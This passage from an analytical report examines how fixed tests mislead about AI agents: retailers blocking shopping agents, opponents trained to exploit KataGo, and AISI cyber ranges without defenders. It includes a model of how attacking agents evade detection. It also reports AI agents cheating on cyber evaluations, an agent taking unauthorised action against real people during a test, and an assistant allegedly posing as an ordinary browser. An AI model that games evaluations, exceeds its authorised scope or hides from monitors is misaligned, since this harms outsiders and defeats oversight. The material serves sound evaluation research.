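The census could understate or overstate how many sites turn agents away. A site that displays its home page may still stop an agent at the login or checkout, and a site that refuses an unfamiliar research program may admit a well-known shopping agent. As a rough illustration, if an agent completes 80 percent of tasks on the shops it can reach but 29.2 percent of shops refuse it, it would complete about 57 percent overall, counting every shop equally. For someone who does half of their online shopping at Amazon,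 a refusal by Amazon alone would cut the completion rate from 80 to 40 percent.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's objections to shopping agents led to the first US appeals court ruling on whether such agents break federal computer-access law. The case concerns Comet, the AI company Perplexity's web browser, which has an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site, according to the ruling as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

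Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's AI assistant entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and passed itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon argued that shopping agents should identify themselves and respect a store's decision to exclude them. Perplexity answered that an assistant acting on a customer's instructions has the same right to use the site as the customer.

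The customer had agreed to let the assistant into the account, but Amazon had not. The legal claims rested on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law.

The rulings so far concern what Perplexity may do while the case continues:

- **March 2026:** The district court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban, which kept the assistant out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site.
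- **By early April:** The court suspended the ban after an order from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports.
- **4 August:** The Ninth Circuit cancelled the ban and sent the case back to the district court.
- **10 September:** The Ninth Circuit left its August ruling in place after Amazon had asked for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

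During the appeal, Perplexity argued that its agent did nothing different from a person using a browser. Amazon called the agent "a textbook violation" of both laws (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). At a hearing in June, one judge worried about the unintended consequences of upholding the ban under a law written decades before such tools existed.

In the August ruling, the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). They also considered the effects on the public. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes them as saying that a ban "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

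The ruling is narrower than some reports suggest. The judges considered only two laws at a preliminary stage, whereas Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, writes that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that the judges ruled on the facts presented. The result might differ for an agent that worked more independently or acted without a user's instruction. The decision also did not require Amazon to serve anyone's agent, and a store can still refuse service through its own terms and technical controls.

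### Retailers respond to Muse and Dots

In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new personal agent, which can shop for its users. Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant entirely. Meta had refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

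Amazon based the block on its conditions of use. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to stay away from, but the file identifies each program by name. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explains that Muse had no name that a website could list there. The dispute over identification in the Perplexity case therefore matters in practice, because a store that can't tell one company's agent from another's, or from a human customer, can't easily admit some and refuse others.

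*Les sites web tel qu'Amazon, Delta et JPMorgan Chase ferment leurs portes*, a French report, describes Delta and JPMorgan Chase, as well as Amazon, shutting out agents such as Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Security may not be a store's only reason for refusing agents. A shopping agent can also serve as a rival storefront, and a store whose customers send an agent loses the chance to advertise to them or suggest other products. Bishop places Amazon's decision in a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

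Shopify, which provides the software for many independent online stores, took the opposite course and welcomed Muse (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*). Its position differs from Amazon's because an agent that compares many small stores can bring them customers who would otherwise go straight to a large one. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that retailers were still divided in November, before the holiday shopping season.

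Meanwhile, payment and technology companies have been developing ways for stores to admit agents on agreed terms. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a shared format for agents to submit orders and for stores to accept or decline them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same month, adds a signed record of what the customer authorised. These systems address part of Amazon's complaint, since the store knows it is dealing with an agent and has agreed to it.

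The number of stores that have adopted such systems is harder to determine. *Get In, Decide, Prove* looked for protocol files at standard addresses on its 555 sites. At 47 sites, at least one of these addresses returned something other than the expected file, nearly always an ordinary web page. A survey that counted every successful response would therefore have overstated support for agents.

### Why access may depend on scale

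A site may tolerate a few agents but refuse millions because blocking them costs money. Suppose each agent visit costs a store 2 cents more than it brings in, through added server load and lost advertising, and that detecting and refusing agents would cost $100,000 a year. At 1,000 visits a day, the store loses only $7,300 a year, so blocking would cost more than it saves. Blocking becomes worthwhile at about 13,700 visits a day, and at a million visits a day the store would lose $7.3 million a year without it.

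Stores can also profit from agents. If each visit earns a store 2 cents, a million visits a day would bring in $20,000, which would justify spending a lot on a separate way for agents to use the site. As the number of agents grows, stores therefore have more reason to either block them or accommodate them, which fits the opposite responses of Amazon and Shopify.

Benchmarks send far too few visits to prompt a website to turn an agent away. Online-Mind2Web averages about two tasks per site. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in about six weeks. If each of them sent the agent to the same store once a month, the store would receive more than 300,000 visits a day. Even a properly run live test of Muse before its launch could have recorded full access to Amazon and still failed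 to predict what access its users would get.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues noticed that bot checks became more frequent as the number of requests from one address rose, so they ran their tests slowly. Their scores therefore apply to an agent that visits each site only occasionally. This observation doesn't show whether the same checks would respond to millions of users at different addresses, and no study here varied the number of agents while holding everything else constant.

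Amazon's behavior is weaker evidence. It blocked Muse within weeks of a very large launch, but it had already sued over Comet in 2025, before Muse and Dots existed. The number of users may have added urgency, but Amazon objected to outside agents before they had that many users.

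## Go programs and opponents trained to beat them

A store can turn an agent away without knowing how it works, but beating an agent at its own task usually takes closer study. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how effective such study can be by training opponents solely to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human.

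In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

David Wu first released KataGo in 2019. It learned by playing against itself, and the 2022 version that Wang and colleagues studied had played about 57 million games. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Go programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, an early version matched ELF OpenGo, a program by Facebook's AI researchers, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 version plays like a weak professional without search and better than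 any human with more than about 128 visits.

### Best response and exploitability

Go ratings come mostly from games between players who have not trained to beat one particular opponent. Game theory offers a stricter measure. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Let u(π, σ) be the average result of a player who uses strategy π against an opponent who uses σ. The best response to π is the σ that makes this result as low as possible. The value of the game, v, is the best average result that a player can guarantee against every opponent:

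v = max_π min_σ u(π, σ).

The exploitability of π is how far it falls short of that guarantee against its best response:

exploitability(π) = v − min_σ u(π, σ).

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, v is 0, and a player can guarantee it by picking each option a third of the time. Suppose a player instead picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

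| Opponent | Player's average result per game |
|---|---|
| Picks at random | 0 |
| Always plays rock | 0 |
| Always plays scissors | +0.25 |
| Always plays paper | −0.25 |

Against paper, the player loses the half of its games in which it plays rock, wins the quarter in which it plays scissors, and ties the rest. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25. A tester who used only random opponents would find no weakness. The paper player isn't good at the game in general, since anyone who always plays scissors would beat it every time.

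An adaptive adversary searches for this best response, which a counterpart that follows a fixed reactive rule never does. In rock-paper-scissors the search is trivial, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can calculate the best response to KataGo. A tester can only train some opponent σ′ and see how it does. The best response does at least as well as σ′, so

v − u(π, σ′) ≤ exploitability(π).

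A trained opponent therefore gives a lower bound on the program's weakness. If the opponent loses, the program may be sound, or the tester may have trained the opponent badly or stopped too soon.

### A million games against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained their opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo that no longer learned. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. Each opponent started with a random network and was trained to win by any legal moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An opponent that loses every game learns little, so training began against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once the opponent won often enough, it moved on to stronger versions and then to versions with more search.

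The first opponent won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Its training took only the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics processor. The opponent created positions in which KataGo passed too early, then ended the game while ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code to prevent early passes, and the same opponent lost all 1,000 games against the changed version.

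They repeated the training against the changed version. After about a million games and 2,223 GPU-days, or 14 percent of the computation behind KataGo itself, a second opponent had found a different weakness. It also beat the original version:

| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

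More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. In five positions from games it had lost, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits. Even 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take turns going first, the value of the game is 0.5. KataGo won 2.7 percent of its games at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability at that setting is at least 0.473, close to the maximum of 0.5.

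The opponent wins by building a small group of stones that appears lost. KataGo surrounds the group with a connected ring of its own stones. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A person who had played Go for a few months might see the danger and save the ring.

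Amateurs beat this opponent easily. A novice on the research team won by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and a public version that played more than 2,300 games on a Go server earned a novice's rank. Amateurs beat the opponent, the opponent beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so a single rating for each player can't reflect all three results. A tester who ranked players by their usual results would place the opponent near the bottom and wouldn't expect it to beat KataGo.

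### Other programs and human players

The opponent also won a few games against programs it had never played before. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5 percent), although its search still modeled the other player as KataGo. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

People did much better with the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the opponent's game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server. Pelrine even won after giving that program nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. The project's *Human games* web page includes Pelrine's win against a KataGo version with 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the strategy against several more programs.

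It took a million games to discover the weakness, after which some study of the game records was enough to exploit it. Professionals and enthusiasts had already used KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from positions with these rings, which Go players call cyclic groups. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of its 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent for another 1,155 GPU-days. The retrained opponent won 47 percent of its games against the same version using 4,096 visits. It used a slightly different form of the attack.

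In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on cyclic positions, which had by then continued for more than a year and included more kinds of these positions. For the second, in each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest opponent and then retrained the opponent against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

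They then trained new opponents against each defended program:

| Defended program | Its visits per move | New opponent's win rate | Opponent's training, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
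| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All but one of these opponents used cyclic groups. The exception, which won 91 percent of its games, led KataGo to give away two stones when a rule against repeating earlier positions would stop it from recapturing.

Testing against a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. With a moderate amount of search, the nine-round program lost only a few percent of its games to the opponents it had trained against, but a new opponent beat it in 81 percent of games at 512 visits. A tester who replayed only the old attacks would have considered the problem solved. Language-model defences have also done much worse against attackers who adapt to them than against fixed attacks.

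The nine rounds of training also made the program weaker in ordinary games. The undefended 2022 version of KataGo won 66 percent of its games against it when both used the same amount of search, so a developer who cared only about ordinary games would have rejected the defence.

KataGo's developer suggested in 2023, in *Go has been un-solved*, that the network judges groups by passing information between neighbouring stones. This shortcut works in more than 99.9 percent of cases but can fail when a group loops back on itself. The developer was more than 70 percent confident that the main reason for the weakness was a combination of convolutional networks and scarce data. Since a transformer has the same weakness, convolution can't be the whole explanation, but scarce data still could be.

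### Why the attacker's budget matters

A report that no opponent beat a program is weak evidence unless it says how much training the opponents received. Wang and colleagues' second opponent played the version of KataGo that could not pass early, set to 4,096 visits. It won 65 percent of its games after 750 GPU-days of training, 94 percent after 1,206 and 96 percent after 2,223. For much of its earlier training, it beat KataGo without search but won almost no games at 4,096 visits. A tester who stopped then would have wrongly concluded that search protected KataGo.

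Tseng and colleagues' results against the nine-round program differ even more. At 4,096 visits, an opponent trained for 1,401 GPU-days won 4 percent of its games, and another trained for 7,337 GPU-days won 59 percent. The program is at least as exploitable as the 59 percent figure implies. The smaller budget may not be the only reason for the gap, because the two opponents also started from different networks and learned different attacks. A report should therefore give the method and starting point as well as the amount of computation.

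Counting the computation spent on an earlier opponent can make an attack look harder than it is. The opponent that beat the May 2024 version used 3,671 GPU-days, but 3,378 of those went into an earlier opponent. Someone who already had the earlier one needed only 293 more GPU-days, or 0.7 percent of the computation used to train the KataGo version it beat. The transformer's 467 percent is misleadingly high because that program had received only 563 GPU-days of training.

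An attacker who uses as much compute as KataGo's developers did can train an equally strong program and win half the games without finding any particular flaw. Results are most informative when the opponent takes much less compute to train than the program it beats and also loses to weak players, as was mostly true of these opponents.

### Developments since 2024

KataGo's developer responded to the new attacks in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of Tseng and colleagues' work, arguing that KataGo has too little data to learn every kind of cyclic group. These groups rarely occur when KataGo plays itself, and they vary in many ways, including their size, the stones inside them and how many free points each side has left. In the developer's view, each opponent learns to exploit one or two flaws and its training doesn't reward finding the rest, so repairing those flaws leaves many others.

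Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks. They remain hopeful because defending against any fixed attack was "quick and easy", as *Adversarial policies in Go* puts it. But finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defence in their nine rounds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an approach that uses less computation and searches directly for situations in which an agent fails, without training an opponent.

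In August 2026, KataGo's developers released a transformer-based network. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the network makes the service's Go analysis significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This improvement in ordinary play doesn't show that the cyclic weakness is gone, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer still had it. But their transformer was much less developed, and they did not rule out that a deeper one would solve the problem. Testing the new network against the old opponents would not show whether it is safe from new ones, because KataGo had already learned to beat old opponents while remaining vulnerable to new ones.

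People can also adapt to KataGo without a million games. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that after losing the first game heavily, Shin chose an opening that left KataGo less room to catch up, and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The reports describe careful play rather than a cyclic attack. Both margins are smaller than the head start, which was worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, so the match doesn't suggest that Shin would win on equal terms.

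### How far the comparison goes

Few real counterparties have the advantages that Wang and colleagues had. A supplier that negotiated with the same agent a hundred times a day would need 27 years to reach a million negotiations, and the developer would probably have replaced the agent long before then. The opponents that Wang and colleagues trained also lost most of their early games. Those losses used only computing time, but a business that experimented this way would lose money or customers.

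These obstacles are smaller when the agent runs on a model that anyone can download or rent. A counterparty could then practise in private, although it might not know the agent's exact instructions and tools. It could also learn a weakness from someone else, as Pelrine did from the game records. The low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that an automatic attack may succeed much less often against a different model, but Pelrine's wins suggest that a person can adapt the attack to that model.

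In Go, an opponent gains only if KataGo loses, but a buyer and a seller can both gain from a deal, and a seller who wants repeat business has a reason not to take everything it can. Attacking and defending computer networks is more like Go. For most commercial agents, exploitability describes the worst case, and average results with real customers should be better.

In other ways the danger is greater outside Go. A Go opponent can only place a stone or pass, while a counterparty in a market can also lie, make threats or wait for a better moment. KataGo also trained from the start against an opponent that was trying to win, whereas many commercial agents have had far less practice against anyone who wants them to fail.

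## Cyber-attack tests on networks without defenders

People who defend a computer network can lock out an attacking agent once they notice it, but most tests of how well AI agents attack networks don't include defenders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, runs its tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. A higher score on these tests suggests a more dangerous agent, so a test that is too easy exaggerates the danger.

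### How the ranges work

AISI's earlier tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in one system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. A real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute began building its own cyber ranges because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

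One range, The Last Ones, divides an attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and works without human help. AISI reports how many runs complete the attack and how many steps the average run completes. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average but finished the attack in only 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

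Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives a clearer example from shorter tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, and it always solved the sixth too once AISI removed the limit.

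In December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported results from AISI's hardest range so far. Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive research, and the agent's goal is to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI had deliberately left a way into its earlier ranges, but not into this one.

| Range | Model | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
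| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

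A technical fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months building the range, and that its chief executive wrote, "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

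A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had planned, which made Zero Energy somewhat easier. Cheating can also inflate scores. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### What AISI declines to conclude

According to AISI's April report, its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. The May report also leaves open how the results would carry over to real-world defended systems.

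Zero Energy has stronger security, including software that automatically protects individual machines, but no person or AI agent watches for attacks and responds to them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the result therefore doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. The environment is still static, since each run faces the same protections regardless of what agents did in earlier runs.

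The lack of a penalty for being detected affects the agent's behaviour as well as its score. A tester could record every action that would have set off an alert, but an agent with no reason to hide may take many such actions that it could have avoided. The record may therefore not show how noisy the agent would be if someone were watching.

AISI said in both April and May that it planned to add active defences. Its list of posts up to late October includes no results from a range with such defences, and neither does Zero Energy, published about five weeks later. Cost may be one reason. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but notes that such tests are much more complex and expensive.

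Live tests help in other fields, but they are difficult for cyber-attacks because an uncontrolled attack could harm outsiders. In August, AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. Zero Energy had no internet access.

### Tests with a live defender

A few researchers have added defenders to the test networks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared how the same attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, performed on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders knew the layout of the network and had administrators' passwords, while the attacker had to discover everything itself. Each run lasted an hour, and the score was the number of flags the attacker captured.

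| Defence | Small network (6 machines, 6 flags) | Large network (30 machines, 30 flags) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 | 18 to 21 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 | 0 |

The defence worked completely when it covered every machine and hardly at all when it covered one of thirty. The results were almost the same whether the defender was Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, the security company where several of the researchers work. The published table gives one result for each combination, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the tests were repeated.

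The zeros don't show what happens when a defender notices an attack. The defenders usually needed 3 to 15 minutes to secure the machines, while the undefended attacker took more than 20 minutes to capture its first flag. Most of the protection was therefore in place before the attacker had achieved much, and a static range with the same settings might have stopped it too. On the large network, these settings also made every server unreachable. The score counted only flags, so a defender could get full marks even if it made the network unusable.

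Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two larger professional ranges, where defenders had a 30-minute head start. On a range modelled on military intelligence, the attacker took over all 16 machines when alone and none against a defender. On a company network, Claude Opus 4.6 as defender cut the number of captured machines by 45 percent and made the attacker about three times slower. With alias2-mini defending, the attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. alias2-mini had detected the attacker ten times sooner than Opus had, but did not respond effectively.

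A follow-up study, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), ran 20 attacks on a company range and a military one. It gave the attacker five profiles, each based on a known hacking group, and used two defender models. All ten attacks on the company range succeeded, while all ten on the military range failed or ended in a stalemate.

Defenders may not explain this contrast. Without defenders in the earlier experiments, an attacker needed about 4 hours to take over the company range and about 48 hours to take over the military one. In the follow-up, the attacker had only about five and a half hours. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would have made no difference because the attackers had run out of ideas and were repeating themselves. But the follow-up had no runs without defenders, so we don't know how far the attackers would have got in the same time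 if no one had opposed them. The study does show that, on the company range, an AI attacker can beat an active AI defender with a head start.

None of these experiments tested a model against a professional human security team, and the attacking model they used is older than the models that solved Zero Energy. The experiments show that defenders can greatly change a result, but they are not enough to estimate how much defenders would lower the latest scores.

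### A simple model of detection

Suppose an attack has k steps, the agent always completes a step unless someone notices it, and detection ends the attempt. If the chance of detection at each step is d, independent of the other steps, the agent finishes with probability

P = (1 − d)ᵏ.

If an attack takes 30 steps and each carries a 5 percent chance of detection, the agent's chance of finishing undetected is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. The same agent would finish every run on a range without defenders. The average number of steps it completes would fall less, from 30 to about 15, so the effect of detection looks smaller if testers report only average progress.

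Small changes in d matter a great deal:

| Chance of detection per step | Attempts finished |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

The true figure could be higher than 21 percent because the agent may try to avoid detection. Suppose it takes ten extra steps to cover its tracks, for 40 in total, and this lowers the chance of detection at each step from 5 to 2 percent. It would then finish 0.98⁴⁰, or 45 percent, of its attempts. On a range without defenders, the extra steps would only use more time and tokens, so this agent would look slightly worse than a less careful one even though it is more dangerous.

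Defenders may also detect an attack without stopping it, as happened when alias2-mini was defending. If they stop the attack only half the times they detect it, the agent's chance of being stopped at each step falls to 2.5 percent and it finishes 47 percent of the time.

Differences between networks also raise the agent's average success rate. If half of all networks never detect an attacker and the other half detect 10 percent of steps, the average chance of detection is still 5 percent per step. But the agent completes every attempt on the first half and 4 percent of attempts on the second, or 52 percent overall. The average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how many networks are at risk.

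The figure could be lower because defenders learn. If nothing changes between attempts, an agent that tries ten times has a 91 percent chance of finishing at least once. Now suppose defenders learn from each failed attempt, and the chance of detection per step rises to 10 percent on the second attempt, 15 percent on the third, and so on. The chance of at least one success in ten then falls to 25 percent, most of it from the first attempt. This protection depends on defenders sharing what they learn. An agent that attacks ten separate companies, each unaware of the others, still has a 91 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

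Learning can help attackers as well. RAND observed one AI model using progress that a different model had made earlier on the same system, which saved time and money. Attackers lose this advantage when testers reset the range after every run, but they may keep it against a company that only partly repairs the damage from an earlier attack.

### When leaving out defenders is cautious

For a government deciding how dangerous a model is, a score that is too low may be a worse mistake than one that is too high. Leaving defenders out of the test is one way to guard against low scores. A model that can't take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended one, and the tester doesn't have to guess how skilled or attentive the defenders will be.

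A model's failure on these tests is strong evidence of safety only if the testers seriously tried to make it succeed. Similarly, a failed attack on a Go program means little unless the attack had a large training budget. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, but Thesis9 reports AISI's view that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failure is only moderate evidence of safety.

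AISI deliberately makes its tests favourable to the model in one respect, by switching off the safeguards that normally make a public model refuse to help with hacking. It said in August that it does this "to best assess the maximum capability of models". It hasn't given the same reason for leaving out defenders, and describes their absence as a limitation it plans to fix.

Even without defenders, a test can underestimate what a model could do. AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through. Some of these features make the test too easy and others too hard, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

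For some targets, the lack of defenders is realistic. A small firm with no security staff may have nobody to notice an attack at night, so a test without defenders could predict its risk fairly well. The same test result could greatly overstate the danger to a bank with a security team on duty around the clock.

Overstating the danger also does harm. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, but only to approved users. If the risk is smaller than the tests suggest, such limits have less benefit and still keep a useful tool from people who protect networks but don't have approval.

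A range also becomes less useful once the best models always finish it. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so their success rates can't show which would do better against defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides more information by scoring evasion separately from other skills. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent in simulated network attacks and 52 percent in evasion, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 percent and 51 percent. If defenders stop most attackers by detecting them, GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol could be much smaller on a defended network than on Zero Energy.

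## What the cases share and how to test for reactions

In all eight cases, testers or investors held something fixed that could change once the agent or strategy was in use.

| Case | Held fixed | Who reacted | Size of the gap | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Line's ranking | Quoted prices | Perhaps traders who bought ahead of the list | 26.2% a year on paper, 16.1% in the fund | The fund may have held other stocks |
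| Money following a strategy | Prices and the strategy's past return | Sellers, and investors who copied the strategy | Momentum: 8.7% a year on paper, 1.5% in funds | Spreads, limits on short selling, lucky backtests |
| Language models as traders | Prices | Copies of one model in a small market | Unknown | High fees, poor strategies, luck |
| Project Vend | Customers who could not make requests | Employees who pressed for discounts | Unknown | The agent's own pricing mistakes |
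| Markets of AI agents | Rivals and the other side's habits | Users who switched to a new rival | Llama 3.3's share of questions fell from 14.4% to 5.6% | Chance, with only ten simulated users |
| Websites | Access | Site owners | 21% of 555 sites challenged or refused a test program | Some blocks are mistakes |
| Go | Opponents who had not studied the program | Opponents trained to beat it | KataGo lost 97% of games to a player that amateurs beat | Very little |
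| Cyber-attacks | A network without defenders | AI defenders | Captured flags fell from 20 to 0 | Defenders secured most machines before the attack got far |

These figures have different units, so averaging them would be meaningless. They also differ in quality. The Go result is the cleanest because Wang and colleagues kept the program the same and changed only its opponent. The Value Line gap is among the weakest because Leinweber disagrees with Opdyke and Kim about whether the fund bought the recommended stocks. For trading agents and Anthropic's shop, nobody has compared the same agent's results in a fixed test and a real one while keeping other conditions equal.

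### Friction, scale, learning and lost access

A loss can come from friction, scale, learning or lost access, and each cause tends to produce a different pattern. Friction costs about the same per order no matter how many orders an agent places, as exchange fees did in the Alpha Arena contest. A loss from scale grows with the amount of money or the number of copies of the agent.

When others learn to exploit an agent, its losses grow as they gain experience. The opponent that beat KataGo needed about a million games, while Anthropic's employees soon discovered that they could talk the shop's agent into discounts. An agent can also lose access suddenly. After Amazon blocked Muse, it no longer mattered how well the agent could shop there.

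The causes often combine. Investors who learn of a published strategy also put money into it, so learning leads to a problem of scale. A website may start blocking an agent only after millions of people use the agent. Separating the causes is still useful because they have different remedies. Trading patiently can reduce friction, but it doesn't help an agent that a shop refuses to serve. Less predictable habits may protect an agent from sellers who study it without lowering its fees.

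### When a fixed test is too pessimistic

Fixed tests can also make an agent look worse than it is. In Xue's volatile markets, DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned an average of 5.0 percent when every order filled immediately, and 7.6 percent when orders faced delays and higher costs. Xue explains that frequent trading was already costly in such a short run, and the stricter rules prevented some of it. The model had not made better decisions, but a tester who subtracted an allowance for friction from the 5.0 percent would have moved the estimate further from 7.6 percent.

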